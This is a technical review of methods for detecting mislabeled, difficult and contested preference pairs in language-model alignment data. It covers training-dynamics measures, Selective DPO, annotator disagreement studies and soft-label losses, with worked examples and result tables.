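The model learned more from the difficult examples than from the easy ones, and on the older test it did better when trained on the difficult examples than on the whole dataset. But it still needed some easy examples. When it was trained on only the most ambiguous 17% of the data, its accuracy stayed at the level of guessing. Replacing a tenth of that subset with easy examples fixed the problem.

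The WinoGrande result doesn't justify concentrating on hard preference pairs. WinoGrande's makers had validated its labels carefully, so most of the hardest third was presumably correct. If a preference dataset has a flip rate of 20% and all the wrong labels fall in the hardest third, then 60% of that third is mislabeled, and a model trained on it would learn mostly from errors.

### Three pairs over five epochs

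For a preference pair, the natural probability to track is σ(m), the policy's implied probability that the chosen response is better. The numbers below are invented. In the first pair, the chosen response is a clear explanation of vaccines and the rejected one is "I don't know". In the second, the chosen response is the short, correct answer about the price cut and the rejected one is the long, wrong answer. The third pair, about the number of days in February 2023, is mislabeled.

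| Pair | Epoch 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Confidence | Variability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines (easy) | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.07 |
| Price cut (hard but correct) | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| February (mislabeled) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

For the price-cut pair, the five probabilities add up to 2.85, so the mean is 0.57. The squared distances from that mean add up to 0.348. Dividing by 5 and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.26.

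The three pairs fall into the three regions after five epochs, but their positions depend on when training stops. After two epochs, the price-cut pair has a confidence of 0.28 and a variability of 0.08, which puts it near the February pair in the hard-to-learn corner. Training for too long can make the mislabeled February pair look ambiguous, much like the hard but correct price-cut pair. If the model memorizes the wrong February label, with probabilities of 0.10, 0.15, 0.40, 0.80 and 0.95, the pair's confidence is 0.48 and its variability is 0.34.

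A pair can also be contested without being "ambiguous". If people are evenly split between two birthday messages, a well-calibrated model would give the label a probability of about 0.5 after every epoch. The pair would then have a confidence of about 0.5 and a variability close to zero, so it would fall in none of the three regions.

### Area under the margin

In *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020) wanted a measure that would better separate difficult examples from mislabeled ones. An image classifier gives each class a raw score, or logit. The margin is the labeled class's score minus the highest score of any other class, and the area under the margin is the average margin over the epochs. A mislabeled photo's margin tends to stay negative until the network memorizes the label, so they stopped measuring about halfway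 through normal training.

"Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking" also sets the cutoff without any checked labels. It moves a small share of the photos into a made-up extra class. A network can learn those labels only by memorizing them, so they show what margins wrong labels produce on that dataset. Any other photo counts as mislabeled if its average margin is below the 99th percentile for the relabeled photos.

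Removing the flagged photos cut the test error from 43.3% to 12.5% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos, after 40% of its labels had been replaced at random. Training on only the correct labels gave 9.7%. The method also helped on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, without any deliberately added errors. Removing the 13% of photos it flagged there lowered the error from 33.0% to 31.8%, while removing photos at random always raised it.

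The method missed most of the errors when they were systematic. Pleiss and colleagues changed 40% of the labels in each class to one particular other class, so every mislabeled bird, for example, was labeled a dog. Cleaning then reduced the test error only from 43.7% to 41.3%. With so many birds labeled as dogs, the network learns that "dog" is a fairly likely label for a bird, and the wrong labels no longer look like isolated mistakes.

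Preference data is closer to this second case, because a wrong label can only point to the one other response. If annotators wrongly choose the more confident answer in 40% of medical questions, those errors form a pattern that a model can learn. For a preference pair, the area under the margin is the average of m. The averages for the vaccine, price-cut and February pairs are 2.78, 0.40 and −2.09, which rank the pairs in the same order as confidence did. The measure gives extreme values more influence than confidence does, but it adds no new kind of evidence. The extra class has no obvious counterpart in DPO, and reversing some labels on purpose instead would accidentally correct some that were already wrong.

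### Second-split forgetting

Another approach measures how quickly a model forgets each example. In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) split each dataset in half. They trained a network on the first half until it predicted every example's given label, including the wrong ones, and then continued training on the second half only. An example's forgetting time is the epoch after which the network never predicts its given label again.

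If a model has memorized the wrong February label, correctly labeled questions about dates in the second half of the data push it back toward "28", and it soon forgets the wrong label. A correct preference between two translations of a Welsh proverb has few similar examples in the second half, so little there contradicts it and the model forgets it slowly. Maini and colleagues proved a version of this for simple linear models and observed it in experiments, where networks forgot randomly mislabeled examples quickly and rare ones slowly. The networks generally did not forget examples that were merely complex, even though they had learned those about as late as the mislabeled ones.

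The method also worked on text. The ten film-review sentences that a BERT model forgot first were all mislabeled, including "Lacks depth", which had a positive label.

The next table shows how well different measures found planted errors when 10% of labels were wrong. Each figure is the probability that a measure ranks a mislabeled example as more suspicious than a correct one, so guessing would score 0.5.

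| Measure | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the network learned the example for good | 0.740 | 0.700 | 0.834 |
| Average confidence during first-half training | 0.947 | 0.860 | 0.786 |
| How often the network forgot it during first-half training | 0.580 | 0.300 | 0.781 |
| Second-split forgetting time | 0.938 | 0.865 | 0.931 |
| Learning and forgetting times combined | 0.958 | 0.926 | 0.957 |

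Forgetting time was far better than learning time, but it clearly beat average confidence on only one of these three datasets. Counting how often the network forgot an example was unreliable, probably because networks learn wrong labels so late that they have little time to forget them.

The difference was larger when the team removed examples and retrained. On CIFAR-10, removing the examples the network had learned last hurt accuracy more than removing the same number at random, which suggests that many of them were rare but useful. Removing the examples it forgot first improved accuracy when the data contained wrong labels, and hurt it less than random removal when the labels were correct.

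Correctly labeled examples can also be forgotten early. When Maini and colleagues trained a network to tell horses from airplanes, among the first examples it forgot were correctly labeled airplanes on green backgrounds and horses on blue ones. The network had been relying on the background, and training on the second half of the data reinforced that reliance. The price-cut pair could likewise be forgotten early if the longer answer wins in most of the dataset's pairs. The method also needs a suitable learning rate, because a network may forget nothing if the rate is too low and almost everything if it is too high.

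### Reducible holdout loss

Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, designed their measure to choose what to train on next. They first train a small model on separate holdout data and record its loss on every training example. During training they compute

reducible loss = the current model's loss − the holdout model's loss

One method trains only on the tenth of each large batch with the highest reducible loss, which is the current model's loss minus the loss of a holdout model trained on similar data. Examples the current model has already learned score low because their current loss is low. Mislabeled examples also score low, because both models have a high loss on them and the difference is small. The examples that score high are those the current model gets wrong and the holdout model gets right.

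Suppose the current policy gives the price-cut label a probability of 0.2, for a loss of 1.61, and the holdout model gives it 0.6, for a loss of 0.51. The reducible loss is the difference, 1.10. For the mislabeled February pair, the probabilities are 0.10 and 0.08, for losses of 2.30 and 2.53, so the reducible loss is −0.23. Selecting by reducible loss therefore favors the price-cut pair, even though the February pair has the higher current loss.

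The CIFAR-10 results are a strong reason not to upweight examples by loss alone. The table shows final accuracy with clean labels and with 10% of labels randomly changed.

| Examples chosen for training | Clean labels | 10% changed |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 87% | 85% |
| Highest current loss | 90% | 28% |
| Lowest holdout loss | 60% | 62% |
| Highest reducible loss | 91% | 91% |

Selecting high-loss examples worked slightly better than random selection when every label was correct. When one label in ten was wrong, it did very badly, because the great majority of the examples it selected were mislabeled. Selecting only examples with low holdout loss also did badly, because it kept selecting easy examples that the model had already learned.

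The weak point of this measure is the holdout model. If that model also prefers long answers and gives the price-cut label a probability of only 0.15, its loss is 1.90 and the reducible loss drops to −0.29, about the same as for the mislabeled pair. Mindermann and colleagues intend the measure to give low priority to unusual examples because these matter less for average accuracy. That makes sense for classifying photos of clothing, but less so for preference data, where a rare pair about a dangerous request may matter more than many ordinary ones.

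### Hardness scores don't identify the cause

In *Dissecting Sample Hardness*, Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2024) ran the broadest comparison of such measures. They created eight kinds of hard example from image and tabular datasets with few known errors, including randomly mislabeled photos, photos with a plausible wrong label (a car labeled as a truck), and correctly labeled photos taken from an odd angle. They tested 13 methods for finding these examples, in over 14,000 combinations of method, data and model.

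Measures based on confidence or margins, including dataset cartography and area under the margin, did best overall and gave the most consistent rankings across runs. Random mislabeling was much easier to find than plausible mislabeling. All the methods got worse as the share of hard examples rose toward one half, and Seedat and colleagues recommend using these methods only when that share is low.

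A developer with suspect preference pairs needs a measure that separates mislabeled pairs from hard but correct ones, and good results across many kinds of hardness don't show that a measure can do this. The main tests asked whether a measure could separate hard examples from ordinary ones, usually with one kind of hardness present at a time. A measure that gives low scores to both mislabeled photos and odd but correct ones would pass the test for each kind, but a developer couldn't tell which kind a low score indicated. Seedat and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their toolkit. They also left out second-split forgetting and reducible holdout loss, which were designed partly to make that distinction, because both require extra training or data.

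### Selective DPO

Gao and colleagues conducted the most detailed study of learning order in preference data. They define a pair's learned step as the first training step after which its DPO margin stays above 0.4. With their β of 0.01, the policy's log-probability margin must rise more than 40 above the reference margin. Unlike the confidence measure in dataset cartography, the learned step is calculated on pairs held out of training, so it shows when the model has learned to predict a pair's label from other pairs, without memorizing it.

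The researchers trained four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters on ten different samples of data each and tracked 300 UltraFeedback test pairs through the 40 runs. The models learned the pairs in much the same order every time. Measuring the learned step requires testing the model after every update, so the researchers substituted the held-out DPO loss, which they call validation loss and which takes less computation. Its correlation with the learned step was between 0.92 and 0.93 for each of the four models.

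Next they trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on two datasets, presenting the pairs from easy to difficult. Performance rose at first and fell once training reached the difficult pairs. Training on only the easy pairs worked about as well in random order as in sorted order, so most of the benefit came from leaving out the difficult pairs. Including the difficult half of UltraFeedback lowered the win rate by 9.4% across the four models.

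Selective DPO applies this by training six models on random halves of the data, ranking every pair by validation loss, and running DPO on the easiest half, from easiest to hardest. The table compares it with ordinary DPO on UltraFeedback. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure how often an AI judge prefers the model's answers to those of a GPT-4 model, and GSM8K is a set of grade-school math problems.

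| Test | Mistral 7B, DPO | Mistral 7B, Selective DPO | Llama 3 8B, DPO | Llama 3 8B, Selective DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.5% | 28.9% | 15.5% | 25.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 15.1% | 27.1% | 18.2% | 24.9% |
| Arena-Hard | 10.4% | 17.0% | 15.9% | 24.1% |
| GSM8K | 30.4% | 14.5% | 54.8% | 48.8% |

The "9-16%" gains in the abstract are the percentage-point differences in the first row. Adjusting for length shrinks them to between about 7 and 12 points, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method favors longer responses. The ordinary DPO scores in this comparison come from Meng and colleagues' earlier paper, so differences in setup may explain some of the gap.

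All four models tested scored lower on the math benchmark GSM8K with Selective DPO than with ordinary DPO, although the difference for Gemma 2 9B was less than a point. The researchers attribute Mistral's drop to its failure to follow the test's answer format and to the removal of math questions, which tend to be among the difficult pairs. Keeping 60% of the data instead of 50% brought Mistral's score back up to 28.6%.

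### Do these results rule out label errors?

Gao and colleagues conclude that the hardest pairs do harm mainly because they exceed the model's capacity, but some of their evidence is weaker than it looks.

A consistent learning order across runs doesn't count against label errors, because models would also learn mislabeled pairs last in every run. For example, if several models all learn from the other pairs that February 2023 had 28 days, they will all fail to predict a label that favors a different number.

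Reversing the hardest 40% of labels failed, but that result is not decisive either. The team tried it only with Mistral 7B, and it could have improved the labels overall only if more than half of that group were wrong. Even if the group contained every error in the dataset, more than 20% of all labels would have to be wrong. Wang and colleagues did raise accuracy by reversing their bottom 20%, and one reason both results can be right is that they reversed a smaller share.

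The team got better evidence from a more selective test on UltraFeedback, in which they reversed only the labels that conflicted with scores from ArmoRM, a separate reward model. This raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate of ordinary DPO from 12.5% to 13.1% for Mistral and from 15.5% to 15.9% for Llama. If obvious label errors caused most of the damage, correcting them should have helped more. However, the test misses errors that ArmoRM shares, and it leaves pairs with two bad responses in the training data.

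Gao and colleagues also printed three pairs from each of three levels of difficulty, which suggest that the two explanations apply to different parts of the ranking. Around the 60% mark, where performance started to decline, the labels were correct but the tasks were hard for a 7-billion-parameter model, such as adding 62,944,725 to a 15-digit number or translating Japanese into Filipino. The researchers judged two of the three hardest pairs to be mislabeled. In one of these, the prompt is only a request to add punctuation, which the rejected response does, while the chosen response goes on to describe the coast of Alaska.

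The style of the responses offers a further clue. In all three of the easiest pairs, the rejected response is written in a childish, giggling voice. In one of the hardest, the chosen response has a similar voice and the rejected response is a plain "Yes." A model that has learned from the rest of the data to avoid this style will rank the "Yes" higher, contrary to the label, and most careful judges would probably do the same. However, nine pairs are far too few to estimate a flip rate.

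The best evidence that capacity matters comes from varying model size. The team trained Qwen 2.5 models on growing shares of its second dataset, Argilla's collection of about 7,000 pairs, adding pairs from easy to difficult, and fitted a curve to the results of ten runs per model size. Performance peaked at 64% of the data for the 3-billion-parameter model, 71% for the 7-billion and 81% for the 14-billion. A wrong label doesn't become right when the model gets bigger, so this suggests many of the pairs between those cutoffs were hard but correct.

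But label errors could produce some of the same shift. Each model's pairs were ordered by validation loss, and a larger model may be better at ranking wrong labels last. If 15% of the labels are wrong, a weak model might spread them over the last 40% of its ranking, so that performance starts to fall early, while a strong model might place them in the last 20%, so that performance peaks later. This could happen even if both models could learn every correct pair. Checking the labels between the 64% and 81% marks by hand would help show whether label errors contribute to the shift.

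A pair's usefulness depends on the model as well as the label. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) criticizes filters that treat quality as a property of the data alone. In line with this, Gao and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model gained less from a ranking made with a 3-billion-parameter model than from its own ranking.

### A map without epochs

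In *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) adapted the idea of a map to measure response quality. They scored each response using an AI judge, a reward model or its similarity to an answer by GPT-4o, then placed each prompt on the map by the mean and variance of its responses' scores. The map doesn't use training epochs, so a high variance means that some responses scored much higher than others, not that a model's predictions changed during training.

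Researchers grouped the third of prompts whose responses varied most in quality, then split the rest into two groups by high and low average quality. Llama 3 8B, trained with SimPO on only the third with good, similar responses, won 25.2% of AlpacaEval comparisons. It won 17.5% after training on all of UltraFeedback and 4.9% after training on a random third. With DPO, the same subset gave a win rate of 17.7%, slightly below the 18.2% for the full dataset. The differences were minor on a smaller dataset with human labels.

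These results suggest that a small quality gap is a poor reason to discard a pair if both responses are good. They need not conflict with Selective DPO, which also removes difficult pairs, because the two methods define difficulty differently. Two good answers can be close in quality and still differ in a way that the model has learned to recognize from other pairs.

The map can't show whether a label is reversed, because neither the mean nor the variance depends on which response is labeled as chosen. Lee and colleagues therefore add a check that compares the dataset's ratings with their own quality scores. For a question about who sings "Jim Dandy" in a film, the check flagged that UltraFeedback had rated a wrong answer, Cher, above the correct one, LaVern Baker. When they trained on the 1% of data with the lowest agreement, replacing the original labels with preferences based on their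 scores improved six of eight results and worsened two.

The check uses cosine similarity, which is badly suited to close pairs. Suppose two responses have dataset ratings of 3 and 4 but quality scores of 0.8 and 0.7. The ratings and scores rank the responses in opposite orders, yet their cosine similarity is 0.98 out of a maximum of 1. Comparing the two rankings is a better way to find reversed labels.

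### What is left after one epoch

Most of the measures from image classification assume that a model trains on the same example many times. Preference training often makes a single pass, as in all the alignment runs by Gao and colleagues. The model then makes only one prediction for each pair before training on it, so the standard deviation is zero. That prediction also depends on where the pair happens to fall in the training order, because a pair in the first batch always has a loss of 0.693, while the model reaches a pair in the last batch after learning from all the earlier ones.

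A developer could test all the pairs at several checkpoints within the epoch. Mindermann and colleagues estimate that computing a loss takes at most a third of the compute of a training step, so testing at five checkpoints would add the compute of up to 1.7 epochs. But at each checkpoint, the model will have trained on some pairs and not others, which makes their probabilities hard to compare. Training a disposable copy of the model for many epochs would provide enough measurements, but the copy might memorize the wrong labels, which makes them look ambiguous.

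Second-split forgetting is the hardest measure to adapt to preference training because it starts from a model that has fitted every label in the first half of the data, and one pass of DPO falls far short of that. Held-out measures are more suitable because they need only one epoch on each part of the data. The six half-size runs in Selective DPO add up to three epochs of training, plus scoring each pair three times.

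Reducible holdout loss would also work in one epoch, but at first it would rank pairs almost the same way as Selective DPO. All pairs begin with the same DPO loss, so those with the highest reducible loss are initially those with the lowest holdout loss. The rankings would diverge later, as the policy learned the easy pairs and the highest reducible loss shifted to harder pairs that the holdout model could predict.

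Avoiding memorization has a price, because a held-out loss gives no sign of what would happen if the model trained on the pair itself.

### Which late-learned pairs to keep

A high current loss is a poor reason to upweight a pair unless the labels are almost all correct. A more defensible rule would upweight pairs that the policy still gets wrong and a held-out model gets right. None of these studies tried this on preference data. The rule also would not upweight a correct pair that contradicts a bias in the whole dataset.

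Discarding pairs according to the order in which a model learns them works better for improving the average answer than for finding mislabeled pairs. Removing the hardest pairs can raise win rates substantially, but the best cutoff depends on the model and has to be tested on more than chat. A developer could reduce the harm to math or translation by ranking pairs within each subject, so that a whole skill doesn't disappear from the data.

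Comparing models of different sizes might help sort the pairs near the cutoff. If a pair's held-out loss falls sharply with a larger model, the smaller model probably couldn't judge it, and the pair is worth keeping for the larger one. If the loss stays high or rises, the label is more likely to be wrong, although a contested pair or a bias that both models share would look the same. A second human opinion would be most useful on these pairs.

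## What do studies of annotator disagreement show?

When annotators disagree about a preference pair, the cause is more often differing taste or an unclear request than a mistake. *Diverging Preferences* provides the most direct evidence, using the individual judgments behind two datasets that had previously been released with only combined verdicts.

Four people judged each of the 10,000 pairs in MultiPref, rating one response slightly or significantly better or calling a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each response from 1 to 5. Researchers counted a pair as contested if annotators preferred different responses and at least one of them had a strong preference. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were contested. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators strongly preferred one response while others strongly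 preferred the other.

### Ten causes of disagreement

The researchers read contested pairs from both datasets and sorted the likely causes into ten categories.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The prompt has several reasonable readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
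| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False claims, broken output and other errors | 14% | 24% |

One prompt is "Pretend you are a postgresql server." One response describes the server's good qualities, and the other prints a command prompt and waits for input. Another prompt is about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two responses are 356 and 53 words long.

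The columns add up to about 160% because a disagreement can have several causes. The researchers conclude that factors such as length, complexity and vague prompts influence over 75% of the disagreements. But they inferred the causes from the responses without asking the annotators, and a pair that differs in length may also differ in accuracy. The percentages also appear to come from 50 pairs per dataset, so 24% would be 12 pairs.

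Errors still matter, because contested pairs that involve them make up between 5% and 6% of all pairs in both datasets (the share of pairs that are contested multiplied by the share of those that involve errors). This isn't the rate of flipped labels, since the majority may have spotted the error.

### Reward models and AI judges pick a winner anyway

A reward model that reflected its annotators' views would score the two responses in a contested pair about equally. The researchers trained several reward models based on Llama 3 8B, including one that predicts HelpSteer2's 1-to-5 scores. That model's scores for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points on pairs where annotators agreed on a winner, and still differed by 1.34 on strongly contested pairs.

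AI judges behaved similarly. With a widely used judging prompt, the judge chose a winner in 73.1% of the MultiPref pairs on which annotators agreed and 76.0% of the strongly contested ones. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 64.6% and 65.0%. A clear verdict from an AI judge therefore doesn't indicate that people would agree with each other.

AI judges also tended to favor the same side when people disagreed. If the disagreement was about whether a model should comply with a request or refuse, the complying response won 68% of the time and the refusal won 18%. For vague prompts, the judge gave responses that covered several interpretations an average score of 8.48 out of 10, compared with 6.94 for those that asked for clarification. AI-generated labels may therefore train a model not to ask for clarification even when its developer wants it to, and a model that disagreed with those labels wouldn't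 necessarily have misjudged the responses.

### Modeling a distribution of preferences

An ordinary reward model has one number for each response, so it can't distinguish two responses that everyone finds equal from two that divide people into opposing camps. The alternative in *Diverging Preferences* predicts a mean reward μ and a standard deviation σ for each response. The difference between the two rewards then follows a bell curve with

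mean = μ_A − μ_B

variance = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

where ρ allows for people judging similar responses similarly. During training, ρ depends on how many annotators called the pair a tie. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong one. The model learns to match the predicted share of each verdict to the annotators' actual votes.

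Suppose the two means are equal. If the difference has a standard deviation of 0.5, the model predicts that 68% of people will call the pair a tie and almost nobody will have a strong preference. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts that 20% will call it a tie and 45% will have a strong preference, split equally between the two responses.

To find contested pairs, the researchers calculate |μ_A − μ_B| − λ(σ_A + σ_B), with λ tuned on separate data. A low value means opinions vary widely compared with the difference between the averages. They also use a second model to predict the full distribution of 1-to-5 scores and find responses likely to receive both ones and fives.

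The detection columns below give the chance that the model scores a strongly contested pair as more divisive than one annotators agreed on. Random guessing would give 0.5.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, trained on majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Ordinary, trained on every vote | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
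| Mean and standard deviation | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Distribution of scores | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

Giving an ordinary model every vote didn't help it recognize contested pairs. The new models did better with little or no loss of accuracy, but even the best was wrong in more than a third of these comparisons. The best model may be good enough to pick pairs for review, but not to decide automatically which labels to soften.

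### What one label hides

One vote per pair can't distinguish a 60–40 split from a unanimous choice, and a few more votes help only somewhat. If annotators as a whole would split 60–40 on a pair, three chosen at random will all agree 28% of the time (0.6³ + 0.4³), and five will all agree 9% of the time. If the split is 90–10, three annotators will still disagree 27% of the time. A 2–1 vote is therefore weak evidence that a pair is contested, and a 3–0 vote doesn't rule it out.

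A label that records a single winner can also hide that people would accept either response. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to mark each of three responses to a prompt as acceptable or not, with three people judging each prompt. On 79% of the 107 prompts, at least two responses had majority support. For example, both 1957 and 1963 can be reasonable answers to a question about Malaysia's independence, since Malaya became independent in 1957 and Malaysia was formed in 1963.

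Participants accepted 65% of all responses. If they had done so at random, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority-supported responses, which makes the 79% less striking. People can also accept two answers and still clearly prefer one. But the study illustrates that a response marked "rejected" in a preference dataset may be acceptable.

### When more votes help

Suppose each annotator independently picks the wrong response 20% of the time. A majority of three is wrong when two or three of them err:

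3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%

A majority of five is wrong when at least three err:

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 5.8%

This works for slips such as misclicks, because different people rarely slip on the same pair. It fails when most people misjudge a pair in the same way. The last column below is for hypothetical annotators who err 10% of the time on four fifths of the pairs and 60% of the time on the rest, perhaps because of a common misconception. Their average error rate is still 20%.

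| Votes per pair | Majority wrong, same error rate on every pair | Majority wrong, some misleading pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 15.2% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 14.3% |
| 7 | 3.3% | 14.4% |
| Very many | 0% | 20% |

In the last column, extra votes remove nearly all the slips but also make the wrong answer more certain on the misleading pairs. With enough votes, the dataset has as many wrong labels as it had with one vote per pair, and a clear majority backs each of them.

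More votes can't settle differences in values either. If people are split 60–40 on whether a blunt answer is better than a gentle one, a thousand votes will measure the split precisely but won't make the 40% wrong.

Some votes may not express a preference at all. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found an annotator who rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In another dataset, one annotator gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a similar request in different words.

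Such inconsistencies don't seem to be purely random, so averaging may not remove them. In the second dataset, the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average, and leaving out highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. This doesn't prove that the consistent annotators were right, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 will look consistent without judging carefully.

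### Asking annotators for their reasons

*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to tell whether a dissenting annotator made a mistake or had a good reason, which votes alone can't show. Four annotators with training in linguistics answered 500 questions about whether a statement follows from a short text, contradicts it or does neither. They could give more than one answer to a question, and wrote a one-sentence reason for each. At least a month later, they reviewed everyone's reasons, including their own, without names attached. An answer counts as an error if none of the people who gave it still thinks their reason makes sense.

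In one example, the text says that a newspaper's price for preprints (advertising inserts) "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents," and the statement is that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two annotators answered "neither", because the text gives no maximum. Another answered "contradicts", because the text says 5 or 6 cents, but later rejected that reason. The fourth answered "follows" and later rejected that too. This leaves "neither" as the one valid answer and the other two as errors, even though two other annotators had accepted the reason for "contradicts".

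The four annotators gave 878 different answers to the 500 questions, and the review identified 129 of them, or 15%, as errors. The remaining answers still averaged 1.5 per question, so removing the errors left much of the disagreement in place.

This definition catches slips well, but it misses any false belief the annotator still holds. It may also count a reasonable minority view as an error if the annotator gave it up after reading what the others wrote. The same procedure would suit preference pairs, since an annotator could give reasons such as "the longer answer gets the percentage wrong" or "I like the warmer tone", and only the first can be checked against the facts.

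### How well models and vote counts find the errors

Weber-Genzel and colleagues then ranked all 878 answers from most to least suspicious using several signals. Average precision measures how close the errors are to the top of the list, where 100 is perfect.

| Signal | Average precision | Errors in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 14.7 | 15 |
| Low average confidence during training | 22.8 | 24 |
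| GPT-4, reading the reasons | 31.3 | 46 |
| Few votes from 100 crowd workers | 32.5 | 35 |
| Few votes from the four annotators | 40.8 | 42 |
| Few approvals of the reasons by other annotators | 46.5 | 47 |
| Few votes from the four annotators, with ties broken by training confidence | 50.4 | – |

Training confidence, the dataset cartography measure that separated planted errors perfectly, was only a little better than random order at finding these real errors. It was still useful combined with votes, perhaps because it relies on different information. GPT-4 found almost as many errors in its top 100 as the other annotators did, and current models would probably do better.

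The comparison may favor vote counts because annotators could see whether anyone else had given the same answer before deciding whether to stand by their own. People with unusual answers may therefore have been more likely to abandon them. Even with the best signal, deleting all of the top 100 answers would have removed more valid answers than errors.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the same data in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, and their results help explain why unusual answers are often valid. They found that the odds of an answer differing from the consensus were about nine times higher on ambiguous questions. This is partly circular, because they identified ambiguous questions from the pattern of answers. But on those questions, annotators mostly stood by their own readings even when others disagreed, and the odds of them later rejecting their own answers were about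 a third lower.

Chew and colleagues recommend a single consensus label when disagreement comes mainly from difficult items, and a distribution of labels when it reflects stable differences between people. They found signs of both sources of disagreement, and stable differences were more prominent, but four annotators are too few to say much about people in general.

Collecting and reviewing reasons took each annotator about 41 hours for 500 questions, so *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) used language models for both tasks. The models were weak at ranking the errors that the human annotators had admitted, with a best average precision of 26.8. Yet removing the answers the models had flagged from a small classifier's training data raised its F1 score (a measure of accuracy) from 0.62 to as much as 0.68. Removing the errors that people had admitted lowered it slightly, to 0.61.

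That result doesn't show that the language models are better at finding mistakes, because the test measured how well the classifier predicted the votes of 100 crowd workers, who also make mistakes. The 0.68 was also the best of 12 combinations of model and method, and the classifier that achieved it matched the full spread of votes slightly worse than the one trained on all the answers.

### Sending selected pairs to people

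If a developer can afford human review for only a small share of the data, reward models can help choose the pairs. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, describe a method developed at Microsoft that works in rounds:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair, and a reward model trains on those labels.
2. The reward model ranks the pairs by how strongly it agrees with each label. The method automatically reverses the labels at the very bottom and sends the pairs just above them to people.
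3. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated several times, together with pairs whose labels the old model agreed with. The process then repeats.

On Anthropic's data, human labels for 6% of the pairs raised accuracy on test pairs from 74.7% to 89.6%. On a set of summaries, human labels for 7% of the pairs raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. Labeling the same number of pairs chosen at random helped far less. In a test that started from the weaker GPT-4o mini, accuracy on Anthropic's data after five rounds was 87.7% with human labels and 75.7% without them.

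However, the "human" labels in these experiments weren't the original ones. The researchers note that wrong human labels become "intertwined with the hard-to-annotate samples" in the reward distribution. Mislabeled and hard pairs both collect at the low end, where the method selects pairs to send to people. Using the original labels would therefore have added many errors, which later rounds would have spread.

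To avoid this, the team trained a reward model on all the original human labels and reversed every label that didn't match the model's prediction. This changed 25% of the labels in Anthropic's data and 20% in the summaries. The team then used the revised labels both as the simulated human answers and as the correct answers for the test. Nobody relabeled any pairs by hand, so the accuracy of nearly 90% partly measures agreement with another reward model.

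The team checked whether the reversals helped. After DPO on the revised labels, the model beat its starting point in 55.7% of comparisons on Anthropic's prompts, against 51.0% with the original labels. For summaries, the figures were 60.2% and 59.4%. Judging by Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ratings, the reversals seem to have done more good than harm. As in the experiment with ten reward models, though, some of the reversed labels may have been honest minority opinions.

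RLTHF makes a good case for concentrating human effort on suspicious pairs, but one more vote on each may not be enough. These are the pairs that a single annotator is most likely to get wrong, or on which people are most likely to really disagree. Having several annotators label each pair and give reasons would cost more per pair, but only a small part of the dataset would need it.

### What to do with a pair people disagree about

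Contested pairs call for a softer target. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that where people genuinely differ, the distribution of their judgments is the truth a model should learn. If a share α of annotators prefers the chosen response, the DPO loss becomes

−α log σ(m) − (1 − α) log σ(−m)

This loss is lowest when m = log(α / (1 − α)), or about 0.41 for a 60–40 split, whereas the ordinary loss has no minimum at any finite m.

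*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) calculates α from the individual votes in datasets such as MultiPref, counting a tie as half a vote for each side. Two votes for the chosen response, one against and one tie would give 2.5 out of 4, or 0.625. A developer can also keep the ordinary loss and draw one annotator's vote at random each time the pair comes up. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) finds that for classifiers this has the same objective on average, but the updates are noisier where people disagree more. The same algebra applies to the loss above. Drawing one vote and keeping it throughout training is riskier, because the model can memorize it.

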